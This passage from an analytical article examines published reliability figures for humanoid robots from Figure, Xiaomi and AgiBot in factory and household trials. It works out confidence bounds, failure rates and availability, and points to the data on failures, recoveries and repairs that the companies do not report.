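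The totals also leave 550 hours unexplained. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the target speed. The robots may have spent the remaining time waiting for the line, working more slowly in the early months, or stopped after failures.

Figure describes hardware failures as minimal and says the forearm failed most often. For its next model, Figure 03, it removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist. The redesign is a sensible response to a recurring fault, but Figure does not give a count of failures, so outsiders cannot calculate the mean time between them.

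Figure gives no count of injuries. Even if there were none, 1,250 hours would be too few to show that the robot is safe. If injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, n injury-free hours rule out only rates above about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. For 1,250 hours, that limit is about one injury every 417 hours, or every 42 shifts.

The record will not grow, because Figure has retired the whole fleet (*F.02 Decommission*, 2026). BMW plans to use Figure 03 for a different job, sequencing logistics parts, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*.

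### Xiaomi's nut-loading robot

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has twice published success rates for the same factory task, four months apart. Its humanoid robots load self-tapping nuts that go into a car's floor. The nuts must line up with locating pins, their internal grooves vary, and magnetic forces disturb the grip, according to World Trade Scanner's *Xiaomi Tests Self-Developed Humanoid Robots in Car Production at Barcelona Mobile Congress*.

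In March 2026, Xiaomi reported a three-hour trial in which its humanoid robots correctly fitted the nuts on both sides of the car 90.2% of the time and kept to the line's 76-second cycle, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). The company called the trial an "internship", meaning a careful, supervised test, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). By July, the reported rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below the rate for people. The rate was 90% for two newer tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

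Three hours allow only about 142 cycles. If each cycle was one attempt, the true success rate in March could have been between about 84% and 94%. A similar range can't be calculated for July because Xiaomi did not report how many parts the robot handled. Xiaomi also left out the cycle time, the uptime and how much of the work the robot did autonomously, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*.

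If the cycle still takes 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles. The robot's 98% success rate is only one percentage point below the human rate of 99%, but it means nearly eight failures per shift instead of nearly four.

The two figures may also measure different things. TechNode calls the human figure a "qualification rate", which normally means the share of finished work that passes inspection. A worker who drops a nut picks up another before anybody inspects the car, so the human 99% probably includes workers' own recoveries. If the robot's 98% counts only first attempts, the robot could overtake people by learning to try again. If it counts finished work, including nuts that a person put right, the robot is more than one percentage point behind.

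### Who repairs the failures, and how long it takes

None of these reports says who dealt with the failed nuts or how long it took. The answer has a large effect on what the robot is worth. If production stops during a repair, the share of the shift in which the robot works is its availability:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to recover)

These are the results for a 76-second cycle, with two assumed repair times:

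| Success rate | Time between failures | Availability, 30-second repair | Availability, 20-minute repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90.2% | 13 minutes | 96% | 39% |
| 98% | 63 minutes | 99% | 76% |
| 99% | 127 minutes | 99.6% | 86% |

If a passing worker can push the nut into place in half a minute, even the robot from March is available nearly all the time. But if a technician has to restart the software and reposition the robot after each failure, the July robot loses a quarter of the shift. Halving its failures would then raise availability by ten percentage points, while cutting the repair time to one minute would raise it by 22. A manufacturer in that position should improve recovery before pursuing the last percentage point of the success rate.

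Failures also take up a helper's time. If somebody has to stand beside the robot all day to deal with eight failures, the factory saves no labour. One person could look after ten such robots only if the average repair took less than about seven minutes, even before allowing for robots queuing for repair. Market Business News similarly counts supervision and the time spent correcting failures as costs of a household robot, on top of the purchase price.

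### Long runs without a "failure"

In May 2026, three Figure 03 robots sorted packages on a conveyor belt for 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. They had to find the barcode on each package and place the package barcode-side down. This is good evidence of endurance, but the robots made mistakes. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, written during the livestreamed run, mentions misjudged grips and dropped bags.

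At that speed, the robots handled a package about every three seconds. If they mishandled one in 100, they would make about 12 mistakes an hour in a run with no "failures". Most of these mistakes would have had no consequences, because the belt ran in a loop inside Figure's own building and brought the same packages round again. In a real depot, a package left barcode up may not reach the right truck.

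Figure also says its software can trigger an automatic reset when a robot gets stuck, and that another robot can take over when one needs maintenance, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. Having a replacement makes the conveyor more resilient, but not the individual robots. To judge either claim, a user would need to know how many resets and replacements there were, and how long each one left the belt without a working robot.

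Even robots with a very high success rate can fail often as a group if they work fast and there are many of them. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot loaded and unloaded tablets round the clock at a Longcheer factory, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). A company press release carried by AAP claims a success rate above 99.9% for AgiBot's robots at Longcheer, at 19 to 20 seconds per operation. At exactly 99.9% and 20 seconds, one robot would fail about every five and a half hours, but the group of eight would have a failure about every 42 minutes, more often than Xiaomi's single station at 98%.

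### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Factories make work easier for robots. BMW's preparations for the Figure 02 pilot included extra safety barriers and partitions and better 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. The parts the robot handles also have a fixed shape and go to a fixed place.

In September 2026, Figure published a test in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. Its robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which were strict:

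- The robot had learned the three tasks in other places. It worked with the sofas and beds it found in each home, and with toys, towels and bedding that were not in its task training.
- One fixed version of the model performed each task in all 30 homes.
- In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. Each towel had a limit of three minutes.
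- Only complete tasks counted, and any intervention by a person for safety reasons made the attempt a failure.

The robot succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a model that had not first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the first result as 237 of 420 attempts and the second as 8.3%. The comparison is strong evidence for the effect of the human data, because both models had the same design and task training, and the evaluators did not know which model they were scoring. But the figures are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes.

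The gap between 98% in a factory and 56% in a home partly reflects the length of the tasks. If the home robot tidied living rooms at its average rate of 56%, and each of 14 toys was an independent step, it would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. Xiaomi's factory robot, at 98% per cycle, would complete 14 cycles in a row without a failure only about 75% of the time. The 96% may be the more impressive result, because handling a new toy under an unfamiliar sofa is harder than handling the next nut at the same station.

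Xiaomi's success rates also drop when the work varies. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which describes the company's newer control model, reports 75% success across four real tasks: packing phones, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing boxes. The model was trained on an average of fewer than ten hours of demonstrations per task, which may partly explain the lower figure.

A household robot that fails four times in ten still leaves its owner with much of the work. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Market Business News reports that Figure's rival 1X, which is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, lets owners book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. A chore finished with an expert's help is a success for the owner, but it should also count as an intervention.

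### How much of the success is recovery?

Figure's household rules counted only successes the robot achieved on its own, which is an advantage over the factory reports. The time limits also left time for second attempts. Figure observed the robot stepping back to reposition, changing its stance, and walking round a bed to correct a bad fold. The company considers this self-correction one of the most important effects of training on human behaviour. However, Infobae describes the improvement as qualitative, and its size can't be determined from the success rate.

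Two robots can have the same success rate but differ in resilience. For example, one robot might make no mistakes in half its attempts and recover in 12% of the rest, while another makes no mistakes in only 10% of its attempts but recovers in 51% of the rest. Both succeed about 56% of the time, but the second is far more resilient and would probably cope better in a home where mistakes are more common. Telling them apart would require reviewing the videos and counting the mistakes in successful attempts as well as failed ones.

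Laboratory benchmarks can't supply the missing number. Multiplying LIBERO-Recover's recovery rates by Xiaomi's failure rate, for example, would combine figures from different robots, tasks and kinds of failure. The simulations also don't include a helper, and in a real factory the helper's response time may account for most of the delay.

Companies probably already record most of the missing information, and could publish the time of each failure, who or what resolved it, how many minutes that took, and what was damaged. An outsider would still need to check a sample of ordinary runs for unlogged failures.
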